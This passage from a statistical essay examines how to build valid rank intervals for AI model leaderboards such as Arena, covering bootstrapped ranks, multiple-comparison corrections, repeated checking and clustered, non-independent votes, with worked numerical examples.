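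Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, analysed a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes and kept the 45 models with more than 2,000 votes each. These are the top nine:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1126.5 | 1120.1 to 1132.9 | 1 to 1 |
| o3 | 1082.7 | 1076.2 to 1089.2 | 2 to 7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1081.4 | 1074.5 to 1088.2 | 2 to 7 |
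| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May preview | 1077.9 | 1067.7 to 1088.0 | 2 to 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1076.5 | 1069.3 to 1083.8 | 2 to 8 |
| Grok 3 preview | 1074.1 | 1066.5 to 1081.8 | 2 to 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, experimental | 1069.6 | 1061.8 to 1077.3 | 2 to 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1063.8 | 1057.9 to 1069.7 | 4 to 8 |
| Qwen3 235B, no thinking | 1044.5 | 1038.5 to 1050.5 | 9 to 11 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has an interval from 1057.9 to 1069.7. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and ChatGPT-4o) have lower ends above 1069.7, so its best rank is 4. DeepSeek R1's lower end is below 1069.7 by less than half a point. The worst rank depends on how many other models have upper ends above 1057.9. All seven models above Gemini 2.5 Flash in the table do, and Qwen3 does not, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's worst rank is 8.

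The 2024 approximate rank equals the best rank. With these intervals, it would rank the nine models 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 9. Arena now gives each model its own place, called the raw rank, and uses the spread to show ties.

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that rule, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are tied, since both could rank anywhere from fourth to seventh. But o3's entire score interval lies above Gemini 2.5 Flash's, so the data support ranking o3 higher.

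The spread uses ordinary 95% intervals, whose coverage holds only for each interval separately, so it does not have the guarantee of the 2024 rank. Its actual coverage depends on how many models have similar scores.

### Resampled ranks and equally strong models

A seemingly easier method is to rank the models in each bootstrap replicate and take the middle 95% of each model's ranks as its interval. This works when the models are far apart. In the worked example, B's true rank is second, and it comes second in practically every replicate.

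Now suppose that A and B are equally strong. The original fit still shows some gap $\hat\delta$ between them, purely by chance, with a standard error $\sigma$. The gaps in the replicates scatter around $\hat\delta$ with the same standard error, so A leads in a share of them close to

$$\Phi(\hat\delta/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The ratio $\hat\delta/\sigma$ itself follows that distribution, and putting a random variable through its own distribution function gives a uniform result. The share of replicates in which A leads is therefore equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

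If A wins 526 of 1,000 votes, for example, it leads in about 95% of the replicates. Equal models would give A a share of replicates at least that high in one study out of twenty, so the 95% is not the probability that A is the better model. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because with a million votes between equal models, $\hat\delta$ is smaller but so is $\sigma$, and the share of replicates in which A leads is as unpredictable as before.

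The 95% percentile interval for a rank still has correct coverage when there are only two models and they are equal. It leaves out one of the two ranks only if either model leads in more than 97.5% of the bootstrap replicates, which happens 5% of the time. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) accordingly warns that ties spoil the coverage of bootstrapped ranks only when there are more than two items.

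The intervals do fail in larger groups. Suppose 100 equally strong models have independent errors with the same standard error. Their estimated scores differ only by chance, but every bootstrap replicate starts from those estimates, as if the differences were real. A model whose estimate was exactly right would get a rank interval from roughly 9th to 92nd. One whose estimate was one standard error too low would get roughly 26th to 98th, which excludes the top 25 places even though the model is as good as any other. If equal models share the best rank, as in Chiang and colleagues' definition, all 100 truly rank first, but only about one interval in ten would contain first place.

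Statisticians knew this long before AI leaderboards existed. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) cites Xie, Singh and Zhang (2009) and Hall and Miller (2009) for the finding that bootstrapped rank intervals have the wrong coverage when there are ties or near ties. Its simulations show the same problem for intervals meant to hold for all ranks at once, and it advises against using the bootstrap for ranks.

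Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, show that the bootstrap distribution of a tied item's rank does not converge as the data grow, because it keeps depending on the chance errors of the original sample. The uniform share for two equal models is the simplest case of their theorem, which covers any fixed number of items with independent data. Near ties cause the same problem when the true difference is about as small as the standard error, and they matter more on a leaderboard than exact ties do.

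Their remedy is to draw smaller samples, of $m$ votes instead of $n$. The replicates then scatter more widely, by $\sigma\sqrt{n/m}$, and A leads in a share of about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\right).$$

With 100 votes drawn from 10,000, this share lies between 42% and 58% in 95% of studies of two equal models, close to the 50% it should be. But the analyst has to choose an $m$ small enough to avoid the original problem and large enough that noise doesn't hide real differences. Hall and Miller show that when there are few items, the best $m$ is proportional to the square root of $n$, but the constant is hard to estimate.

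Xie, Singh and Zhang proposed smoothing the rank instead. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022), which applies their method to academic journals, describes the method as replacing the jump in the rank with a gradual change and then widening the interval to allow for near ties. The method also requires choosing how much to smooth.

### How badly resampled ranks do in simulation

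Neuhof and Benjamini measured the failure on simulated benchmark scores, not on votes. They generated 10 or 30 models with known true scores and gave each model 10 or 200 observations. To create ties, they replaced some of the true scores with their mean. They repeated each setting 500 times and compared bootstrapped rank intervals with intervals built from pairwise tests corrected for multiple comparisons.

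Without ties, the bootstrap intervals had a coverage of 98.4% and the corrected ones 99.9%. With ties, the bootstrap's coverage fell to 66.1%, while the corrected intervals still reached 98.4%. These figures are averages over settings with nominal levels of 90%, 95% and 98%. At the 95% level, with ties and uncorrelated models, coverage was as follows:

| Models | Observations per model | Bootstrapped ranks | Corrected tests |
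|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 71% | 98 to 99% |
| 10 | 200 | 76 to 77% | 98 to 99% |
| 30 | 10 | 57% | 99% |
| 30 | 200 | 57 to 58% | 99% |

Twenty times as much data raised the bootstrap's coverage by only about 6 percentage points with 10 models and hardly at all with 30, as the theory predicts. The test is demanding because of how Neuhof and Benjamini define a true rank. If five models tie for places 3 to 7, each of them holds all five ranks, and its interval has to contain every one.

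The corrected intervals achieve their coverage by being wider than the bootstrap intervals, mainly in small samples. With 10 observations per model, no ties and a nominal level of 95%, they were about twice as wide or slightly more. With 200 observations and ties, they were only about a fifth to a third wider. They are also wider than a 95% interval needs to be, since their coverage was 98% or more.

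The bootstrap can still be used for leaderboards. The difference between two scores is a smooth quantity, and resampling measures its uncertainty well whether or not the true difference is zero. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* bootstraps intervals for all the differences of interest, then converts them into intervals for ranks. These are valid in large samples regardless of the number of ties.

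### From pairwise tests to rank intervals

To find the ranks that model $j$ could hold, one compares it with every other model $k$ and counts the clear results. The standard error of each comparison comes from the covariance matrix $V$ of the scores:

$$z_{jk}=\frac{\hat\theta_k-\hat\theta_j}{\sqrt{V_{jj}+V_{kk}-2V_{jk}}}.$$

A large positive $z_{jk}$ means that model $k$ is better than model $j$, and a large negative value means that $k$ is worse. If $a$ models are clearly better than $j$ and $b$ are clearly worse, the rank interval of $j$ among $M$ models runs from $a+1$ to $M-b$.

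The covariance $V_{jk}$ matters a great deal when a study ranks few models, but little when it ranks many. If $M$ models are equally strong, each pair receives the same number of votes, and the mean score is fixed, then the errors of any two scores have a correlation of $-1/(M-1)$. This correlation is $-0.5$ for the three models of the worked example and $-0.02$ for 45 models. Neuhof and Benjamini's 45 scores average exactly 1000, so treating their errors as independent gives nearly the right answer.

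The threshold for a clear result has to depend on the number of comparisons. Suppose all 45 models were equally strong and we called another model better whenever a one-sided test reached the 2.5% level. Each model would be tested against 44 others, so on average we would wrongly place 1.1 models above it.

Holm's correction limits the chance of even one such error. For $K$ tests with a total error rate of $\alpha$, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th with

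$$\frac{\alpha}{K-i+1}.$$

Holm's procedure goes through the p-values from smallest to largest, accepting each result as clear until one misses its threshold. The smallest must pass the Bonferroni threshold, $\alpha/K$. Each later threshold is easier to pass, because after a correct result there is one fewer comparison that could give a false result. The procedure is valid however strongly the tests depend on each other. Neuhof and Benjamini apply it twice for each model, once for the models above and once for those below, each at 2.5%, so the rank interval has a total error rate of 5%.

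A version of Claude Sonnet 4 in 32nd place shows the effect. Its score of 977.0 is 15.5 points above that of the next model, o3-mini, at 961.5. This lead is 3.16 times its standard error of 4.9. Holm's procedure first classifies ten other models as clearly worse than Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison with o3-mini comes eleventh, when 34 remain, so its one-sided p-value has to be below 0.025/34, or 0.0007. That requires a lead of 3.18 standard errors. The actual lead is just short of this, so the procedure stops. The models in 34th and 35th place, where the evidence is weaker still, also remain unresolved, which makes the worst rank of Claude Sonnet 4 35. Its rank spread, however, ends at 32, because its score interval does not overlap with those of the three models below it.

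### Why the rank spread comes so close

The corrected rank interval equals the rank spread for 23 of the 45 models, is wider for 21 and is narrower for one. Most differences are only one or two places at either end. Claude Sonnet 4 has the largest change, from 27–32 to 25–35. One might have expected an uncorrected method to do much worse.

It does well because requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap is a strict test. Suppose two scores have independent errors with the same standard error $s$. Their intervals separate when the gap exceeds $2\times1.96\,s$. The standard error of the gap is $\sqrt2\,s$, so the test requires

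$$z > \frac{2\times1.96}{\sqrt2}\approx 2.77.$$

Equal models exceed this threshold, in either direction, only 0.56% of the time instead of 5%. A Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons gives almost the same threshold, so the overlap rule unintentionally corrects for multiple comparisons by an amount that suits a group of about ten similar models.

If all the scores are equally precise, the rank spread has coverage of about 96% for a model in a group of ten equal models. Coverage would fall to about 88% if all 45 models were equal. Arena's models lie between these cases. Their scores span 236 points, so most pairs are easy to separate, and each model has only a few close competitors.

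Holm's threshold starts at 3.25 standard errors with 44 comparisons and falls towards 1.96 as comparisons pass it. It reaches the overlap rule's 2.77 when nine comparisons remain. A model in the middle of the list seldom reaches that point, because only about half of the others are above it and half below, so its corrected interval tends to be wider than its spread. Only the last model, Magistral Medium, has a corrected interval narrower than its spread, at 44 to 45 compared with 43 to 45. Holm's procedure finds clear evidence that 42 models are better than it, which leaves two comparisons and lowers the threshold to 2.24. Mistral Small 3.1 leads it by 2.43 standard errors and passes, although their score intervals overlap.

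The strictness of the overlap rule also varies for reasons unrelated to the number of comparisons. If one model's margin is three times the other's, the threshold is 2.48 instead of 2.77, so the rule protects less well against errors about new models with few votes. The choice of reference matters too. In the worked example, the intervals of A and B don't overlap if A's lead exceeds 18 points with B as the reference, 21 with the mean fixed and 37 with C as the reference, although the correct margin for a single comparison is 18 in all three cases. With many models, fixing the mean brings the threshold close to 2.77. Corrected tests of differences give the same ranks under any reference.

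### One model's rank or all the ranks

Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals have marginal coverage, which means that each one has at least a 95% probability of containing its model's true rank. That suits a company that wants to know where its own model stands, provided it picked the model before looking at the results. A reader who scans the whole table for striking results needs simultaneous coverage, which means a 95% probability that all the intervals are correct together. If all 45 models were equal, the overlap rule would wrongly separate at least one pair in about 77% of repetitions.

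Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, give a method for the rank of one model chosen in advance. (Bradley-Terry-Luce is another name for the Bradley-Terry model.) They start from an approximation for the error in a score:

$$\hat\theta_i-\theta_i\approx\frac{\text{wins of model } i-\text{expected wins}}{\sum_j n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of votes between models $i$ and $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ wins. The denominator is the curvature that model $i$'s own votes provide. The approximation treats the opponents' scores as known, which is reasonable if there are many opponents and their errors average out. With equal strengths and equal numbers of votes, it overstates the standard error by a factor of $M/(M-1)$. That is 2% for 45 models but 50% for three.

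If $s_i$ is one over the square root of that denominator, the method works as follows:

1. Give the chosen model an ordinary 95% interval, $\hat\theta_i\pm1.96\,s_i$.
2. Give every other model $k$ the interval $\hat\theta_k\pm(1+c)\sqrt{2\ln M}\;s_k$, where $c$ is a small positive constant.
3. Count the $n_1$ intervals that lie entirely above that of the chosen model and the $n_2$ that lie entirely below it.
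4. Report the ranks from $n_1+1$ to $M-n_2$.

The other models need wider intervals because all of them have to be right at once. As $M$ grows, the chance that any of them is wrong goes to zero, which leaves the whole 5% for the chosen model. (The paper's formula for the first interval multiplies by $1/s_i$ where it should multiply by $s_i$, as the paper's own limit theorem implies.)

For 45 models, $\sqrt{2\ln M}$ is 2.76. With the published standard errors and ignoring $c$, the method gives Gemini 2.5 Flash the ranks 4 to 8 and Claude Sonnet 4 the ranks 25 to 35, the same as Holm's correction. This is as expected, because for equally precise scores the two intervals separate at $(1.96+2.76)/\sqrt2$, or 3.3 standard errors, which is close to Holm's starting threshold. The method is unsuitable for small studies. With three models, $\sqrt{2\ln M}$ is only 1.48, so the intervals meant to be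 safer would be narrower than the ordinary one. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the method to rank ways of measuring how uncertain a language model is.

Simultaneous ranks require intervals for all pairs. Forty-five models form 990 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them raises the threshold to 4.05 standard errors. Bonferroni ignores the fact that the comparisons share scores. If o3's score is too high by chance, all 44 of its comparisons err in the same direction. Avelar Menendez and colleagues take this into account with the largest standardised error among all the comparisons:

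1. Estimate the covariance matrix of the scores. They do so with the bootstrap.
2. Draw many sets of score errors from a normal distribution with that covariance.
3. In each set, divide the error of every difference by its standard error and record the largest absolute value.
4. Take the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold $t$.
5. Call one model better than another if the interval for their difference, plus or minus $t$ standard errors, lies entirely above zero.

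If every interval for a score difference contains the true difference, then every order the intervals establish is correct, and every rank interval contains the true rank. The method therefore needs no separate theory for the jumps in the ranks.

For 45 equally precise scores with independent errors, $t$ is about 3.95, the value from Tukey's test for comparing all pairs of means, which is slightly below Bonferroni's 4.05. Simultaneous coverage widens the rank intervals only moderately. ChatGPT-4o's lead of 3.8 standard errors over Gemini 2.5 Flash is no longer enough to separate the two, so the ranks of Gemini 2.5 Flash widen from 4–8 to 3–8. These intervals are still far narrower than those from the chi-squared region of 2024, because the coverage guarantee applies only to the comparisons that determine ranks.

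*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same kind of maximum for leaderboards that choose pairs adaptively and add AI judges' predictions to the human votes. It also certifies a model as in the top $k$ if the worst rank in its interval is at most $k$, and as outside the top $k$ if the best rank is greater than $k$. With simultaneous ranks at a threshold of 3.95, this rule certifies Gemini 2.5 Flash as in the top eight but outside the top two.

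*csranks* (2024) describes an R package that implements Mogstad and colleagues' confidence sets for ranks. Avelar Menendez and colleagues build on the same confidence sets. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that the package assumes normally distributed estimates and does not suit small samples.

### Ranks for particular kinds of prompt

Rank intervals widen quickly when models are ranked on narrower types of prompt. Avelar Menendez and colleagues let each model's score vary with the type of prompt and applied this to ten models in the same set of 140,000 votes, leaving out ties. They estimated ranks for prompts with just one of ten tags, such as code, mathematics or creative writing. The leading model's interval was confined to first place in only one category, prompts that ask for something specific, where Grok 4 led. In mathematics, the interval for the leader, Qwen-Max, ran from first to seventh,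 and for technical accuracy the interval for Grok 4 covered all ten places.

The result for Grok 4 needs some caution. The table contains 100 marginal 95% intervals, so about five should miss the true rank even if every assumption holds. The 95% guarantee does not apply to an entry that a reader picks out because it is the most striking.

Sharing information between categories can narrow such intervals. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) assumes that a few underlying abilities explain how models perform on all types of task. It tests this approach on 81,150 Arena votes between 30 models in ten categories, an average of fewer than 19 votes per pair in each category. Sharing information gave much tighter rank intervals than a separate Bradley-Terry fit for each category, and the advantage was largest where votes were scarce. The gain depends on the assumption. If a model had an unusual strength in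 one category, the votes from the other nine would tend to hide it.

### Checking the ranks again and again

All these methods assume that someone computes the intervals once, from a number of votes that did not depend on the results. But people look at leaderboards every day, and each look is another chance to see a false result. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally accurate models on a benchmark and checked their rank intervals 200 times as the results came in. With a nominal error rate of 5%, standard methods produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

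Khosravi and Huo's own method keeps its guarantee no matter how often one checks the results or when one stops. It measures the evidence that one model is better than another by the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that it is. If the model is not better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler's money has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. The method needs scores for all the models on the same items, so it does not apply to votes.

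For votes, Khosravi and Huo point to a 2026 method by Gu and colleagues, which also allows pairs to be chosen adaptively. It uses a Bonferroni correction over every ordered pair of models. With 45 models there are 1,980 ordered pairs, so each comparison is allowed an error rate of only 0.0025%. The resulting rank intervals will be wider than Arena's spread at any single moment, but they stay valid for a reader who checks the rankings every day and acts as soon as a new model seems to have taken the lead.

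## 2026: votes that are not independent

Confidence intervals for scores and ranks depend on an estimate of how much the scores would vary if a new set of votes were collected. The ordinary bootstrap and sandwich formula treat each vote as an independent draw from one population. Votes by the same person or on the same prompt may violate this assumption. If such votes tend to agree, they contain less information than the same number of independent votes, and the intervals come out too narrow.

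### How votes come to depend on each other

Someone who likes long answers with many headings will tend to favour the same models every time they vote. One vote may also influence the next. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found this effect in AI judges that accepted or rejected 30 research proposals one after another, in 200 shuffled orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals after a rejection and 66.6% after an acceptance. People who vote several times in one sitting may be influenced in a similar way, though the experiment did not test people.

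Votes by different people can depend on each other too. If a model misreads a prompt, it may lose to every opponent on that prompt. The dependence is stronger when people compare the same answers repeatedly. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark of six video models, has 2,696 votes on 750 combinations, each apparently made up of two models and one prompt. That averages about 3.6 votes per pair of videos, and a video that happens to be worse than its model's usual output counts against the model in each of those votes.

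Voters' habits widen the intervals only if they push the same scores in the same direction. Always picking the answer on the left does not widen them if the site assigns sides at random, because the habit then favours no particular model.

### The design effect

Suppose the votes come in clusters of $m$, and any two votes in a cluster have a correlation of $r$. The variance of an average of the votes is then larger than for independent votes by a factor called the design effect:

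$$1+(m-1)\,r.$$

Each vote shares its cluster with $m-1$ others, and its covariance with each of them is $r$ times the variance of a single vote. The design effect is therefore $1+(m-1)r$, and the interval widens by its square root.

Modest differences between people can produce a correlation of 0.1. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time on average, but the rate varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.155, two votes by the same person on that pair have a correlation of $0.155^2/(0.6 \times 0.4)$, or 0.1. Roughly two thirds of people would prefer A between 45% and 75% of the time.

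By 21 January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 each. If the correlation between one person's votes is $r=0.1$, the design effect is 1.17 and the intervals should be about 8% wider. This correlation is an assumption, and it may well be smaller for a whole leaderboard, because many of a person's votes concern unrelated models.

A few heavy voters could make the problem much worse. When clusters differ in size, $m$ in the formula becomes

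$$\frac{\sum_q m_q^2}{\sum_q m_q},$$

where $m_q$ is the number of votes in cluster $q$. This is the cluster size that an average vote belongs to, and large clusters dominate it because they contain more of the votes. If 900 of the 90,051 users had cast 100 votes each and the rest had shared the remainder equally, the average would still be 2.7 votes per user. But the average vote would come from someone who had cast 38, and with $r=0.1$ the intervals should be 2.2 times as wide.

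In the worked example, suppose that 30 people had cast the 3,000 votes on models A, B and C, 100 each, and that the correlation between votes by the same person was only 0.05. The design effect is then 5.95, so the margin for A's lead over B rises from 18 to 44 points, and the votes are equivalent to about 500 independent ones. Asking the same 30 people for more votes would help little, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only $30/0.05 = 600$ independent votes.

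*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the extreme case in which all votes form one cluster. If the correlation between votes is 0.01, it takes 99 votes to match 50 independent ones, and no number of votes can match 100 independent ones.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, checked the formula on repeated coding tests. They ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems, and an automatic judge decided whether each program passed. The median correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.744. With that correlation, the formula predicts intervals 1.99 times as wide as they would be if all runs were independent. Resampling the problems, and then the runs within each problem, gave intervals 2.05 times as wide.

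Votes from a panel of AI judges can be even less independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) uses 21 configurations of AI judges to check product labels and finds a mean correlation of 0.36 between their errors. By the same formula, the 21 judges provide about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. The correlation is 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family provides more information than adding one from a family already on the panel.

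### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters instead of single votes, so that each replicate preserves the dependence within them. If the clusters are people, it works as follows:

1. Group the votes by person. Call the number of people $Q$.
2. Draw $Q$ people at random, with replacement.
3. Put all the votes of each drawn person into the new dataset, twice if the person was drawn twice.
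4. Refit the Bradley-Terry model to the new dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and read off the intervals as in the ordinary bootstrap.

The number of votes now varies between replicates, because a person who cast many votes may appear three times in one replicate and not at all in another. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies the method to AI outputs grouped by test item. It gives each drawn item a new identifier so that two copies of an item count as two clusters. A plain Bradley-Terry fit doesn't use the identifiers, but they matter if the refit includes a term for each person or computes clustered standard errors.

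Missing losses become a bigger problem when the bootstrap resamples people instead of individual votes. In an earlier example, model D had lost 4 of its 20 votes, and 1.8% of the ordinary replicates contained none of those losses, so D had no finite score in them. If one person had cast all four of those votes, about 37% of cluster replicates would leave that person out, and a percentile interval for D's score would have no upper limit.

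The cluster bootstrap also gives up some of the computing time saved by reducing votes to counts. With 50 models, an ordinary replicate requires drawing at most 3,675 counts. A cluster replicate of the January 2024 data requires drawing from 90,051 people and adding up their 243,329 votes. Counting each person's votes beforehand hardly helps, since someone with two or three votes seldom sees the same pair twice. The fit remains fast, because the votes are again summed into a table of 3,675 counts. A program can merge people with identical records, such as everyone whose only vote was for A over B, and draw a single count for each such group.

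### The clustered sandwich

A formula can do the same job with one fit. In the ordinary sandwich, the middle matrix adds up the product of each vote's gradient $g_t$ with itself. The clustered version first adds the gradients within each cluster:

$$u_q=\sum_{t\in q}g_t,\qquad V_{\text{cl}}=\frac{Q}{Q-1}\,H^{-1}\left(\sum_{q=1}^{Q}u_q u_q^\top\right)H^{-1}.$$

Suppose A beats B with a fitted probability of 0.6, and one person votes on that pair ten times. If A wins all ten, each residual is 0.4. The ordinary formula adds $10\times0.4^2=1.6$ to the middle matrix, whereas the clustered formula adds $(10\times0.4)^2=16$. If A wins exactly six of the ten, the ordinary formula adds 2.4, but the clustered formula adds nothing because the residuals cancel. Clustering therefore widens the intervals when each person's votes are more consistent than independent votes would be, and can narrow them when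 they are less consistent.

The argument connecting the ordinary bootstrap to the ordinary sandwich also works for clusters. If each replicate takes only one Newton step from the original fit, the cluster bootstrap reproduces this formula without the factor $Q/(Q-1)$, which corrects for a small number of clusters.

### Six comparisons from four answers

The votes in *What Proves You Wrong*, a benchmark of research ideas, are not independent because the same answers are compared repeatedly. Four language models each wrote a proposal for each of 200 sets of four papers. The proposals for one set form six pairs, which makes 1,200 comparisons. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each pair in both orders. The researchers merged the two verdicts into one outcome, since counting them separately would have doubled the apparent sample. They fitted the scores to the 950 pairs for which the judge picked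 the same winner both times.

As mentioned earlier, the intervals were 11% to 27% wider when the researchers resampled whole sets instead of pairs. In Elo points, the widths were:

| Model | Resampling pairs | Resampling sets | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.6 | 51.9 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.1 | 52.5 | 22% |
| GLM-5 | 42.6 | 54.0 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.1 | 57.8 | 20% |

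Each proposal takes part in three comparisons, so one weak proposal can give its model three losses. If we treat those three comparisons as the cluster, the increases correspond to correlations between 0.12 and 0.31.

The models' order never changed, but it was easy to recover because the smallest gap between neighbours was about 90 points and the widest clustered interval extended only 29 points to each side. For models a few points apart, a 27% increase could decide whether they count as tied. The human judges, three computer science students, assessed only 90 of the pairs. Their majority verdict matched the AI judge's on 34 of the 39 pairs where both verdicts were clear.

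### People, prompts or both

On a site like Arena, visitors write their own prompts, so most prompts come from only one person. Clustering by person therefore accounts for both kinds of dependence. Clustering by prompt changes almost nothing, because most clusters contain a single vote, and for those the clustered formula is the same as the ordinary one.

When Lee clustered the standard errors by prompt in an analysis of Arena votes, they stayed the same, with a median ratio of 1.000. But prompts rarely repeated within a pair of models. Among pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, more than 99.9% of prompts appeared only once for a given pair. The test shows that repeated prompts are harmless within a pair, but it does not measure the effect of repeated voters.

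Prompts do recur across the whole dataset. Arena's public file of August 2024 has 1,799,991 votes, according to *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), and the official notebook reduces them to 1,670,250 by thinning out the votes on the 0.1% most repeated prompts. Those prompts must therefore have accounted for at least 7% of the votes. Lee identified prompts by Arena's question ID and looked within pairs of models, so that count could easily have missed a common greeting typed by thousands of visitors. In the later release of about 140,000 votes, prompts almost never recur across pairs, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*.

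Studies with a fixed set of prompts are harder, because every person judges many prompts and many people judge every prompt. Clustering by person alone misses the dependence between two people's votes on the same prompt. A standard remedy, if nobody votes twice on the same prompt, combines three covariance matrices:

$$V_{\text{people}}+V_{\text{prompts}}-V_{\text{votes}}.$$

The first two are clustered sandwich matrices and the last is the ordinary sandwich matrix. Subtracting the last one avoids counting the variance of each single vote twice, since both clustered matrices include it.

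The obvious bootstrap equivalent, which resamples people and prompts separately and weights each vote by the product of the two counts, is too conservative. If the votes were independent, it would overstate their variance about threefold and make the intervals about 70% too wide.

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models one kind of dependence in AI judges' votes. It estimates how strongly each judge favours the first answer, longer answers and answers from its own model family, then clusters the remaining errors by prompt. In simulations, its 95% intervals covered the true win probabilities 94.4% to 95.2% of the time. The theory requires many independent prompts, and the intervals describe an average over the chosen judges. The approach would not work for Arena's visitors, because 2.7 votes per visitor are too few to estimate several biases.

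The right unit also depends on what the ranking is meant to describe. In the coding tests of Zhou and colleagues, intervals that treated all runs as independent were about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. They were about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about only those 99 problems, because differences in difficulty between fixed problems are not sampling error. Similarly, a company with ten reviewers should cluster by reviewer if it wants to know what its customers prefer, but need not if it only wants to know what those ten prefer.

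### When there are too few clusters

In *CoArena*, Kovuru and Jannu (2026) describe their platform, where two AI agents carry out the same task on identical computers and people judge the results without knowing which agent produced which. They cluster votes by judge and publish intervals only when the judges outnumber the model's parameters. In their hypothetical example, five agents have 211 votes. If 211 people cast them, the leading agent scores 1140, with an interval from 1073 to 1206. If three people cast them, no agent gets an interval. Kovuru and Jannu expect a young arena to depend on a few people, many of whom judge their own tasks.

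The rule exists because the cluster sums $u_q$ add up to zero at the fitted scores, so $Q$ clusters can vary in at most $Q-1$ independent directions. Five agents have four independent score differences, but three judges provide at most two independent directions. The formula would therefore give some combination of the scores a standard error of zero or nearly zero, which would be an artefact of having too few judges.

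Having slightly more judges than agents avoids this failure but doesn't guarantee good coverage, because the standard error is itself uncertain when it comes from a handful of people. If everyone casts the same number of votes and the cluster sums are normally distributed, nominal 95% intervals for a score difference, calculated with the usual 1.96 standard errors, have the following coverage:

| People | Clustered sandwich | Cluster bootstrap | Multiplier needed with the sandwich |
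|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 75% | 4.30 |
| 7 | 90% | 88% | 2.45 |
| 20 | 94% | 93% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 94% | 94% | 2.01 |

The last column comes from the t distribution with $Q-1$ degrees of freedom. Six judges would satisfy Kovuru and Jannu's rule for five agents, yet an interval of 1.96 standard errors would have only about 89% coverage. Coverage is even lower when judges cast unequal numbers of votes, because the result then depends mainly on the judges who voted most.

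Resampling single votes can be far worse than any entry in the table. *WorldJen* resamples single votes from seven people, who cast an average of 385 each. A correlation of just 0.02 would give a design effect of 8.7, and the nominal 95% intervals would contain the true value only about half the time. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech synthesis systems in Indian languages, had each rater judge 150 sentences and drew 500 bootstrap samples from the preferences. If it resampled single votes, a correlation of 0.05 would mean the intervals should be 2.9 times as wide.

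The bootstrap can also be unreliable when there are few clusters. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, which had 20 items, reports a p-value for one effect of 0.025 by the usual formula and 0.18 by a cluster bootstrap that rescales each replicate by its own standard error. The effect kept its sign in 99.5% of replicates. The p-values differed because a few replicates had hardly any of the rare outcome, which made their standard errors unstable. The same problem can arise in small voting studies when a model has very few losses.

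### Votes without user identifiers

The clustered formula requires a record of which votes belong to the same cluster, and the vote totals don't include that. In the worked example, A's 600 wins over B in 1,000 votes could come from 1,000 people voting once each, or from ten people voting 100 times each, six always for A and four always for B. Calculated from this pair alone, the margin would be 22 points in the first case and about 220 in the second.

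LMSYS included an anonymised user ID in its July 2023 release of 33,000 conversations with votes, so anyone can measure the correlation between a person's votes. Those votes date from the site's first months, and the correlation may have changed since. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* uses later Arena data that has no such ID, so it treats each vote as coming from a separate user.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, faced the same gap in 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government platform similar to Arena. They studied how the style of an answer affects its chance of winning, and resampled whole calendar weeks as a partial check. The interval for the effect of bold text on the odds of winning widened by about 30%, from 16.0–22.4% to 15.2–23.6%. The interval for variety of vocabulary widened by about 18%, but the one for bold text in a fuller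 model narrowed slightly. Resampling weeks keeps together the votes a person casts within one week, but it also captures changes in the models and visitors from week to week, so it doesn't isolate the widening due to individual voters. It also separates the votes of people who return in a later week.

Platforms are better placed to do the calculation. Chiang and colleagues compared the votes from each IP address with the historical pattern to detect anomalous users, but they did not cluster their sandwich intervals. An IP address is an imperfect stand-in for a person, since a household or office may share one and a traveller may use several. A platform could still cluster by address or account and publish only the resulting intervals, without releasing users' identities.

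## 2025 to 2026: errors that resampling votes cannot show

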